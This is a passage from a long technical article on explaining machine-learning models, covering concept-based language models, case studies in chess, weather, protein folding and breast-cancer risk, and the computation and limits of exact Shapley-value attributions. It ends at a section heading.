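Parts of the last step are opaque too. Nobody knows what a discovered concept means until someone investigates it, and the residual has no meaning by design. Guide Labs tried removing the residual, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but put it back because the model lost too much capability. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer. That figure includes discovered concepts, so the share from concepts with ready-made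 labels is smaller.

The labels can also be incomplete. If the network's "sports" concept also carries information about gender, the arithmetic will still be exact, but a reader will misunderstand what the concept contributed. A developer looking for bias could see a large score for "sports" and find nothing wrong with it.

### The argument against explaining models afterwards

Madsen and colleagues chose this design because they think post-hoc methods cannot guarantee a correct explanation. Ordinary training optimises a network only for good predictions. It doesn't require the network's internal activity to form meaningful units, or any explanation to reflect the calculation that produces the output. A post-hoc method may therefore find meaningful units that the network never uses.

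Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads some fact from a network's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The probe can be perfectly accurate even if the network doesn't use that fact to predict the next word. When a method deletes a word and leaves a blank, the output of most language models may only reflect how they handle strange input, because they are not trained on blanks. Steerling was trained to fill in blanks, so a blank is a familiar input that stands for missing information.

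They add that even a correct explanation describes only one network in the Rashomon set. Steerling's list of known concepts stays the same from run to run, so its explanations are easier to compare, although the weights still differ.

This is a good argument against trusting a post-hoc explanation without checking it, but it doesn't show that such explanations are usually wrong, and developers can check them. Guide Labs itself uses integrated gradients, a standard post-hoc attribution method, with a blank as the baseline, to find which words in a prompt mattered. To find relevant training examples, it retrieves text similar to the output, but Madsen and colleagues say this similarity does not show that the examples influenced the output.

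### Chess

Chess allows a direct comparison between knowledge that people wrote down and knowledge a network learned. The chess program Stockfish looks many moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. Until 2020 it computed that score from concepts that experts had written into the program, such as king safety and pawn structure. Its developers then added a small neural network that takes basic facts about the position as input. They trained it on the program's own evaluations of millions of positions.

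Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the first results. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63% of the points for a lead of 93 Elo. In another 40,000 games with more time and processing power, the lead was 89 Elo.

The gap then grew. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, tested both evaluations in a later version of Stockfish and found a difference of 295 rating points, which means the network would take about 85% of the points in a direct match. Another programmer objected that the developers had spent years adapting the search to the network, which put the handwritten evaluation at a disadvantage. The objection is fair, because nobody knows what the same years of work on a handwritten version would have achieved. However, the newer search did the handwritten evaluation no obvious harm. An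 older entry on Pohl's list, labelled as the final handwritten version, is rated 3470, and the newer program with its network switched off is rated 3484. An estimate in Stockfish's documentation, as reposted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the gap at about 250 points.

The developers kept the handwritten evaluation for five releases, hoping it might supply useful inputs to the network or the search, but it never did. When they deleted it in August 2023, it made up about a quarter of the program's code and was used only for positions that one side had almost won. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* puts the loss of strength at roughly 2 Elo. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

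Users lost the breakdown of each score. The old evaluation could list its terms, so a player could see that a position scored badly because of an exposed king, whereas the network gives only a total. The developers could manage without the breakdown because they judge a change by whether the program wins more games. Before removing the old evaluation, they ran three tests of 100,000 games each.

### Weather and proteins

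The older weather forecasting models are readable in a different sense. They divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A scientist can read each equation, understand what it represents and test it separately. But nobody could follow all the arithmetic behind one forecast, so these models are not transparent in the way a points table is.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of past weather. It was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. It also produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In February 2025, the European centre began issuing forecasts from its own neural network alongside those from its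 physics model.

Meteorologists still need the physics model. GraphCast was trained on data from a reconstruction of past weather in which the European centre had used a physics model to fill the gaps between observations. When a network produces an odd forecast, meteorologists have no equation to inspect, but they can compare it with the physics model's forecast or wait a few days and check it against the actual weather.

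Predicting the shape of a protein is a similar problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Older programs searched for shapes with low energy, using formulas based on physics and on known structures. Since 1994, research groups have tested their methods in a regular contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the decade up to 2016, the best entries typically scored around 40 out of 100 or less on the hardest proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 scored 87.

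Across the contest, its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The second-best entry's error was 2.8 ångströms, but that group also used neural networks, so the gap does not measure the advantage over readable methods. The earlier scores are a better comparison, although the improvement since then also reflects years of growth in the data available to everyone.

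AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without describing the forces or steps that lead to it, so a biologist who wants to know why a mutation makes a protein unstable needs other methods. But the network does estimate how reliable each part of its prediction is, and a laboratory can check an important structure by measuring it.

### Breast-cancer risk

Sometimes the opaque model's advantage is smaller than people assumed. Mirai, a neural network that researchers at MIT published in 2021, estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. It combines four X-ray views in a way that doctors can't follow. In 2024 Jon Donnelly and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, published a simpler version called AsymMirai.

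AsymMirai keeps the first part of Mirai, which turns each region of the picture into a list of numbers. It compares each region of the left breast with the matching region of the right, and bases its risk estimate on where they differ most. A radiologist can see which region that is and judge whether the difference looks important. AsymMirai is not fully transparent, because the numbers still come from an opaque network, but the reasoning after that point is short enough to follow.

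Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on about 210,000 mammograms from nearly 82,000 patients:

| Period | Mirai, AUC | AsymMirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50. The difference between the two models is statistically clear, and a screening programme might well decide that it matters. But AsymMirai recovered most of Mirai's advantage over guessing by using only differences between the two breasts, an idea any radiologist understands. In a group of 183 women for whom AsymMirai kept highlighting the same tissue over several years, its AUC for cancer within three years was 0.92. That group is small and unusual, so the figure is weak evidence about screening in general, but it suggests that doctors could use the highlighted region to tell which risk scores to rely on.

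### What the cases have in common

The fields where readable models did much worse than opaque ones had raw inputs: tokens, the squares of a chessboard, amino acids or measurements on a grid. Unlike a column in a payments table, a single amino acid carries little information by itself, because its effect on the protein's shape depends on others that may be far along the chain. Similarly, a bishop's value depends on where the pawns are. People can write down some of these interactions, as Stockfish's developers did for years, but a network can learn many more from enough examples, which all of these fields had.

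Developers in these fields also find out quickly whether a model is accurate. They can play 100,000 games of chess, wait for tomorrow's weather or check a prediction against existing text, so an opaque model is less risky to use. Mirai's developers also had raw images and a great deal of data, but it can take five years to learn whether a prediction about a new patient was right. A fault could go unnoticed for a long time, so there is more reason to build a version that doctors can question, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

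Quick feedback also covers only what developers measure. They can see a language model's error on the next word immediately, but that error doesn't show whether the model will mislead a user or fail on an unusual request. To find out, they need other evidence, including explanations of what the model is doing.

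## Checking whether an exact attribution can be computed

A team that has settled on an opaque model should check whether it can compute exact attributions for the model's outputs. An exact attribution still depends on the baseline, but the calculation adds no error, so engineers can rule out sampling as the cause of a surprising score. The exact calculation usually takes far too long for a large network with many input features, but it is practical for some combinations of model type, number of features and output to be explained.

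Most of the research concerns the *Shapley value*, a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features could be added. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's profit among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's output as the profit.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose a model has *n* features, which together form the set *N*. For any subset *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the output when the features in *S* keep their values from the case in question and all the others take their baseline values. Adding feature *i* to *S* changes the output by *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). The Shapley value of *i* is

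*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all *n*! orders in which the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the full output minus the baseline output, so *φ*₁ + … + *φₙ* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). Researchers on explanation usually call this completeness.
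- Symmetry: two features that always contribute the same amount get the same score. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every *S* without *i* and *j*, then *φᵢ* = *φⱼ*.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets zero. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every *S*, then *φᵢ* = 0.
- Additivity: if one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. If *v* = *u* + *w*, then *φᵢ*(*v*) = *φᵢ*(*u*) + *φᵢ*(*w*).

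Suppose a version of the hospital's X-ray network also takes in the patient's age. The engineers want scores for three features: the metal tag (T), a cloudy patch in the lung, which radiologists call an opacity (O), and the age (A). They hide the tag or the patch by painting over it, and hide the age by entering the average age. Then they run the network on all eight combinations:

| Features present | Output |
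|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| T | 0.60 |
| O | 0.30 |
| A | 0.10 |
| T, O | 0.70 |
| T, A | 0.60 |
| O, A | 0.40 |
| T, O, A | 0.80 |

There are six orders in which to add the features. In the order T, O, A, the tag raises the output from 0.10 to 0.60, the patch raises it to 0.70 and the age to 0.80. The contributions in every order are:

| Order | T | O | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, O, A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
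| T, A, O | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| O, T, A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| O, A, T | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A, T, O | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| A, O, T | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.70, the difference between the full output of 0.80 and the baseline output of 0.10. The tag alone raises the output by 0.50 and the patch alone by 0.20, but together they raise it by only 0.60, so the formula subtracts half of the 0.10 shortfall from each. Age alone has no effect but adds 0.10 when the patch is visible, and the formula splits that gain equally between age and the patch.

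### How the work grows

Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Three features have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 60 have more than 10¹⁸. If the network can process 1,000 pictures a second, running it on every subset takes about 17 minutes for 20 features and 37 million years for 60.

Network size affects only how long each run takes, so engineers can compute exact Shapley values for a network of any size if they group the pixels into a few regions. With 16 regions, they need 65,536 runs, which take about a minute. But each score describes a whole region. If the tag shares a region with the patient's shoulder, the engineers won't know which one mattered. If they replace hidden regions with content from 100 other X-rays and average the results, the work grows a hundredfold.

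Running the model on every subset of features is the crudest method, and for some models there are much faster ones. Researchers use computational complexity theory to find out which models those are. In this theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Doubling the number of features might multiply an efficient algorithm's running time by eight, whereas it squares the number of runs needed to cover every subset.

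The relevant class, *#P* (pronounced "sharp P"), consists of counting problems, such as counting the ways to divide a list of weights into two piles of equal total. Checking one division is easy, but each added weight doubles the number of possible divisions. A problem is *#P-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in the class. Almost all computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. Hardness describes the worst cases in a family of models, so a particular network may still be easy to explain.

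### Which models are easy

Computing Shapley values involves counting because *v*(*S*) is often an average over many possible values of the missing features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the features are statistically independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output.

One half of the proof follows from efficiency, because subtracting the sum of all the scores from the output leaves the average. For the other half, Van den Broeck and colleagues compute the average repeatedly, each time slightly raising the probability that the features take their values from the case in question. Each result gives one linear equation, and solving the equations gives the total value of all subsets of each size. These totals are enough to compute the Shapley scores, because the weights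 in the Shapley formula depend only on subset size.

Exact scores are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees because the averages they require are easy to compute. Computing them is #P-hard for neural networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) neurons and even for logistic regression, which most people would call transparent. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and the curve makes the average hard to compute. Engineers can avoid this problem by explaining the log-odds, which is the total before the curve is applied. The score of feature *i* is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average value.

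Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, found an efficient algorithm for computing exact SHAP scores for yes-or-no decision trees and some related models, again with independent features. They also found that approximation can be hard for models that raise an alert if any of several combinations occurs, such as a new device with a foreign merchant, or a large payment with a new account. Under widely believed assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee to get within a chosen percentage of every score for these models, or even to tell which of two features has the higher score. Sampling can still get within a fixed amount, such as 0.01, but it can't reliably distinguish much smaller scores from zero.

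### Three ways to leave a feature out

The difficulty also depends on what stands in for the missing features. SHAP has three common variants:

- *Baseline SHAP* takes all missing values from a single input *z*, so *v*(*S*) is the output for a mixture of *x* and *z*.
- *Interventional SHAP* repeats this for many inputs *z* drawn from the data and averages the outputs.
- *Conditional SHAP* averages the output over cases that match *x* on every feature in *S*.

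When only the tag is present, interventional SHAP fills in the age using patients from both hospitals, while conditional SHAP uses only patients whose X-rays have a tag. If those patients are older, the two variants will generally give different scores. They give the same scores when all the features are independent.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out many of the combinations. In simplified form:

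| Model | Baseline SHAP | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP, dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Efficient | Efficient | Hard |
| Groups of trees that output a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

These results explain why popular software can compute exact scores for boosted trees in seconds. The TreeSHAP algorithm typically computes interventional values. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf tests only a few features, so the algorithm can calculate the path's contribution without listing all the subsets. By additivity, the scores for hundreds of trees are the sums of the scores for each tree. This works for XGBoost's total before the cut-off, but not for the final yes or no, because applying the cut-off gives a result that is no longer a sum over the trees.

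TreeSHAP's developers set out to compute a conditional version. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that this problem is #P-hard and gave an example in which the published algorithm gets the wrong answer. They found conditional values hard to compute even for a model that just returns the value of one feature, because every other feature that helps predict it can also get credit. A team that uses such software should therefore check which version the software computes.

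### Width, depth and additive models

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines what makes exact SHAP hard to compute for *binarized* neural networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is either −1 or +1. The computation is hard even with a single hidden layer. But if the width (the number of neurons in a layer) stays fixed, computation time grows only polynomially with depth and the number of features.

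Their method converts the network into a chain of small tables and multiplies them together. The running time is roughly *R*^*W* times a polynomial, where *W* is the width and *R* measures how many inputs must agree before a neuron switches on. If *R* is 5, a width of 10 gives a factor of about 10 million, and a width of 100 gives about 10⁷⁰. The method may therefore be feasible for a deep, narrow network, but most useful networks are hundreds or thousands of neurons wide. The result doesn't extend to networks with ordinary weights, where exact attribution is hard even for a single sigmoid neuron.

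Exact Shapley values are usually easy to compute for an additive model if the output is the total score. A feature's Shapley value is then its curve's value for this case minus the curve's average. In the fraud example, a new device adds 2.1 to the total. If that curve adds 0.3 on average across payments, the device's Shapley value is 1.8.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this no longer works when the company wants to explain the decision to raise an alert, because that decision depends on whether the total passes a threshold, and exact SHAP for the thresholded output is #P-hard. Even explaining the total can be hard if the curves are neural networks or boosted trees and the features can take a huge range of values, because finding a curve's average is then itself hard.

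Bassan and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to sort continuous values into a limited number of bins, as developers of EBMs usually do, which makes the total easy to explain. The second is to round the model's coefficients. If every curve takes values in steps of 0.1 and the total lies between −10 and 10, only 201 totals are possible. An algorithm can go through the features one at a time, tracking how likely each total is, without listing every combination. This makes the alert decision feasible to explain too, but the explanation applies to the rounded model.

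### Exact bounds for small neural networks

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduces *VeriSHAP*, an algorithm that computes exact scores for ordinary neural networks without always running the network on every subset. It borrows techniques from neural network verification, where researchers try to prove statements about all of a network's possible outputs. The algorithm has three steps.

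First, it groups the subsets by which features are present, absent or still undecided. It starts with one group, in which every feature is undecided.

Second, it finds lower and upper bounds on a feature's contribution within each group. Each undecided feature gets a switch that can take any value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the algorithm works out, layer by layer, how low and how high each neuron's value could go. For example, if a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, and *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −1 and 2. The algorithm then multiplies each group's bounds by the group's total Shapley weight and adds them up to get guaranteed bounds on the score.

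Third, the algorithm refines the groups that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. It splits each in two, according to whether some undecided feature is present, and computes new bounds. It repeats this until the bounds meet or are close enough.

In the X-ray example, the engineers want the tag's score, and four subsets leave out the tag. Suppose the first bounds show only that the tag adds between 0.30 and 0.60 to each of them, so its score lies in that range. The algorithm then splits the subsets into those with the patch and those without it, and each group has a total weight of one half. The tag always adds 0.50 without the patch and 0.40 with it. If the new bounds are tight enough to show this, the score is exactly ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.45, and the algorithm can stop without examining the four subsets separately.

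The algorithm can stop early when the network behaves almost linearly within each group. For a linear model, the bounds meet in the first round. In the worst case, the algorithm has to keep splitting until every subset is in its own group, so the exponential growth remains.

### What VeriSHAP can handle

Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on small networks trained on public tabular datasets, using interventional SHAP with 100 background cases and a ten-minute limit. They compared it with ExactSHAP, a well-optimised program that evaluates every subset. The table gives median times for ten cases from each dataset. A dash means the program ran out of time or memory, and "within 10%" means every score is known to within ±10% of the network's output.

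| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
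| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

VeriSHAP computed exact scores with up to 2²⁵ subsets of features (about 34 million) and bounds within 10% with up to 2⁶⁰. It reached the 10% level in 13 seconds on a sonar network with 60 features but could not reach it on three other datasets, which had 28, 56 and 58 features. The number of features is therefore a poor predictor of whether VeriSHAP can compute bounds this tight.

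Bounds within 10% are good enough for some purposes. If the X-ray network outputs 0.80, they give each score to within 0.08. The tag's score might lie between 0.37 and 0.53, which is large. The age's score might lie between −0.03 and 0.13, so the engineers couldn't tell whether age had raised or lowered the output.

Boetius and colleagues also explained a small classifier of handwritten digits. They divided a picture into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, which has more than 10¹⁹ subsets, and computed exact scores in 34 seconds. After 25 seconds, the bounds were tight enough to show the pattern of scores. This case was favourable because the algorithm could prove that the output stayed the same across many subsets. One likely reason is that the baseline was a black image and much of a digit picture is already black, so hiding the black patches changes nothing.

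The networks in the table are tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 64 neurons. On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues tried networks with up to 32,768 neurons and found that the time grew only in proportion to the network's size. But four neurons are enough to reach 99% accuracy on that task, so the larger networks had probably learned much the same simple function. Replacing the usual piecewise-linear neurons with smooth "tanh" ones raised the time from 25 to 670 seconds.

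A team can tell early whether VeriSHAP is likely to work. Across the tabular networks, the width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the amount of splitting needed to get within 10% (0.96 on logarithmic scales), so there is little point in waiting if the first bounds are extremely wide.

For now, VeriSHAP may be most useful for checking faster methods that estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. LeverageSHAP's estimates were closer to VeriSHAP's exact scores than those of the popular KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR did well on some datasets and badly on others. Earlier tests of these estimators had to use very small problems or tree models, where exact scores were available, and TreeMSR's results on trees did not show that its accuracy would vary so much on neural networks.

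### Features that guarantee the output

Another kind of exact explanation uses no scores. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the model's classification, whatever values the others take. Formally, *S* is sufficient for the input *x* if *f*(*x_S*; *z*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible setting *z* of the features outside *S*. Researchers also call a sufficient set an abductive explanation, usually when removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

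*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the standard way to find which features are enough to guarantee the class. The method starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time. For each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the other remaining features still guarantee the class. If they do, it drops the feature; otherwise, it keeps it.

Suppose the X-ray network reports pneumonia whenever its output is at least 0.50, and each feature can take only its present value or its baseline value. The engineers can drop the age from the explanation, because the tag and the patch together give at least 0.70. They can also drop the patch, because every combination with the tag gives at least 0.60. They can't drop the tag, because the output could then fall to 0.10. That leaves the tag alone as the explanation. If it is in the picture, the network reports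 pneumonia whatever the lungs look like, which is a more direct warning to a developer than a score of 0.45.

The procedure needs only one check per feature, but each check is a hard problem when the model is a neural network. The answer can also depend on the order of the checks, because an input may have several minimal sets. Finding the smallest of these sets is even harder.

To save time, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the network with a smaller, simplified one, built so that any set sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. The set may be larger than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the network and shrinks the set. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations from a similar kind of abstraction for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Exact methods are already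 infeasible there, and a chest X-ray has far more pixels. Researchers also usually let the pixels outside the set change only slightly, so the guarantee doesn't cover every possible image.

### A checklist

1. Choose the output to explain. A total score or the log-odds is often much easier than a probability or a yes-or-no decision.
2. Choose what stands for a missing feature, and check that the software computes that variant of SHAP.
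3. If the model is linear, additive or a sum of trees, look for an exact algorithm made for it.
4. Otherwise, group the features as coarsely as the question allows. With up to about 20 groups, run every subset.
5. With more groups and a small network, compute VeriSHAP's first bounds, and continue only if they are reasonably narrow.
6. If the question is what guarantees a classification, try a verifier, and note how far it lets the other features vary.
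7. If none of this is feasible, use an approximate method, and first compare it with exact scores on a smaller version of the problem.

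## What the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

Suppose a model with one feature computes *f*(*x*) = *x*², the input is 1 and the baseline is −1. Both outputs are 1, so a complete attribution must give the feature a score of zero. Yet raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output to 1.21. The score is exactly the change in output between the baseline and the input, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that the model ignores *x*.

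So a team that has to settle for approximate scores should ask what it could have learned from exact ones. Axioms such as completeness determine how a method divides the difference between two outputs among the features. Developers usually want to know something else, such as whether the output would change if they altered one feature a little.

### When exact scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about what the model does when one feature moves a short distance from its current value. The first might be that the output rises with the feature, and the second that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and uses some rule to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis.

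The rule's *specificity* is its lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis, over all models for which that hypothesis is true. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis, over all models for which the second is true. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 whatever the rejection rate.

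The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline cases.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of one-feature curves, each feature gets the score it would get if its own curve were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

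The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously near its current value and that some baseline cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of moderate size. Under these conditions, specificity plus sensitivity is at most 1 for every rule based on the scores, so none can guarantee better results than guessing.

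The proof constructs two models that have the same score but behave in opposite ways. Suppose a fraud model is a sum of curves, the baseline payment is 100 euros, and the company wants to explain a payment of 500 euros. Completeness and linearity require the score for payment size to be the curve's height at 500 minus its height at 100. One curve rises steadily from 0 at 100 euros through 2 at 500. Another rises from 0 at 100 euros to 3 at 400, then falls through 2 at 500. Both give a score of 2, but a slightly larger payment would raise the first model's total and lower the second's. A rule that uses only the score must reject with the same probability *p* in both cases, so it is right about one model with probability *p* and about the other with probability 1 − *p*.

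For a small enough change in the payment, the slope of the curve at 500 euros gives the right answer because it doesn't depend on the baseline. On this question, the slope is more reliable than the methods that satisfy the axioms, even though it doesn't satisfy them itself.

### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over models, and training might rarely produce the worst-case models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't that rare. The first is a calculation for the models *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x* at the input *x* = 1, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of the models. For example, if *n* is 2 and the baseline cases are split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the score is 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. Their signs differ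 when *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

The other is an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets. It used ten neural networks trained on each dataset and 20 test cases, moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. The experiment tested whether the scores could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain slopes, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

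The image results are weaker evidence about debugging than they seem. Each feature was a single pixel, but engineers looking for a metal tag care about a region of many pixels and would cover the whole region. The tabular results are more worrying because the features were ordinary columns and the questions were ones a loan applicant or developer might ask.

The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, in which case the scores do reveal its behaviour. The proof covers only interventional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about the baseline itself. For example, if the model is a sum of curves, a score of 2 for the payment's size means the total would fall by exactly 2 if the company replaced that size with the baseline size.

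Methods outside the theorem also have limits. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from all the models that a user considers possible given the output. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these models to a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels. Slopes and counterfactuals are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow, and slopes do if the function is known to be fairly flat and smooth. Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex models one case at a time is bound to fail. That is a serious problem for a patient, but less so for a developer, who can also run the model.

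### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that developers state the question precisely, then run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether a feature matters near its current value, a developer can try random nearby values and check whether the output changes. This test never flags a feature that has no effect, and more evaluations make it less likely to miss one that does.

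The number of evaluations needed depends on how many features vary together. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and a developer wants to know whether changing them by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect such an effect over 90% of the time. A single pixel would need only a handful. The calculation assumes that the output never changes faster than the input, and a network whose output does would need more evaluations.

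Often the question is simpler and can be answered with only a few runs of the network, as when the hospital's engineers paint over the tag. They should try more than one way of covering it, since the network might react to the paint itself.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Even when a score describes one model correctly, it may not describe the next one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

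- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: the ranking stays the same when developers retrain the model with a different random seed.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated and training can produce models that order them in opposite ways. For example, income and debt-to-income ratio often carry similar information about a loan applicant. Suppose one training run produces a model that gives income the higher score, and another produces a model that gives the ratio the higher score. A complete ranking has to put one first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

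Caraker and colleagues checked the four-line proof by computer. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the opposite orderings occur. This is plausible when two features are nearly interchangeable, because many models in the Rashomon set will use one in place of the other. It is less likely when one of two correlated features is clearly more useful. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings, and on a breast-cancer dataset, pairs of retrained models ranked two features in opposite orders 48% of the time.

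The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models with different seeds and average the scores. Interchangeable features then come out roughly tied, so the method does not order every pair. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. But the least stable pair in the breast-cancer data still changed order about 30% of the time with 25 models.

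Another limitation of averaging is that it describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, whereas a hospital needs to know what its own network relies on. Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend single-model scores for debugging a deployed model, but warn about instability. If retraining moves the credit from the tag to the texture of the film, the engineers should test both, because a network that ignores one may depend on the other.

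### Irrelevant features with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with sufficient sets, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the model's output. It calls a feature relevant to a case if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that needs all its features, and irrelevant otherwise. Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

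The smallest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 over all four rows, 1 when only feature 1 is fixed at 1, and 1.25 when only feature 2 is fixed at 1. Adding feature 1 first therefore raises the average by 0.25, and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, which gives it a Shapley value of zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25, and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit.

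The axioms still hold. Feature 2 affects the output when feature 1 is 0, and the Shapley formula counts that effect even though feature 1 is 1 in this case.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. For 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. But their counts imply that this happened on at most about 10% of the inputs across all the functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this problem exist for any number of features.

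They also trained small decision trees on six datasets. The exact ranking put an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 3% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. The popular SHAP software, which approximates the exact values, reproduced their order in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases. Even the exact ranking, however, was often a poor guide to which features guaranteed the output.

### Changing what the scores measure

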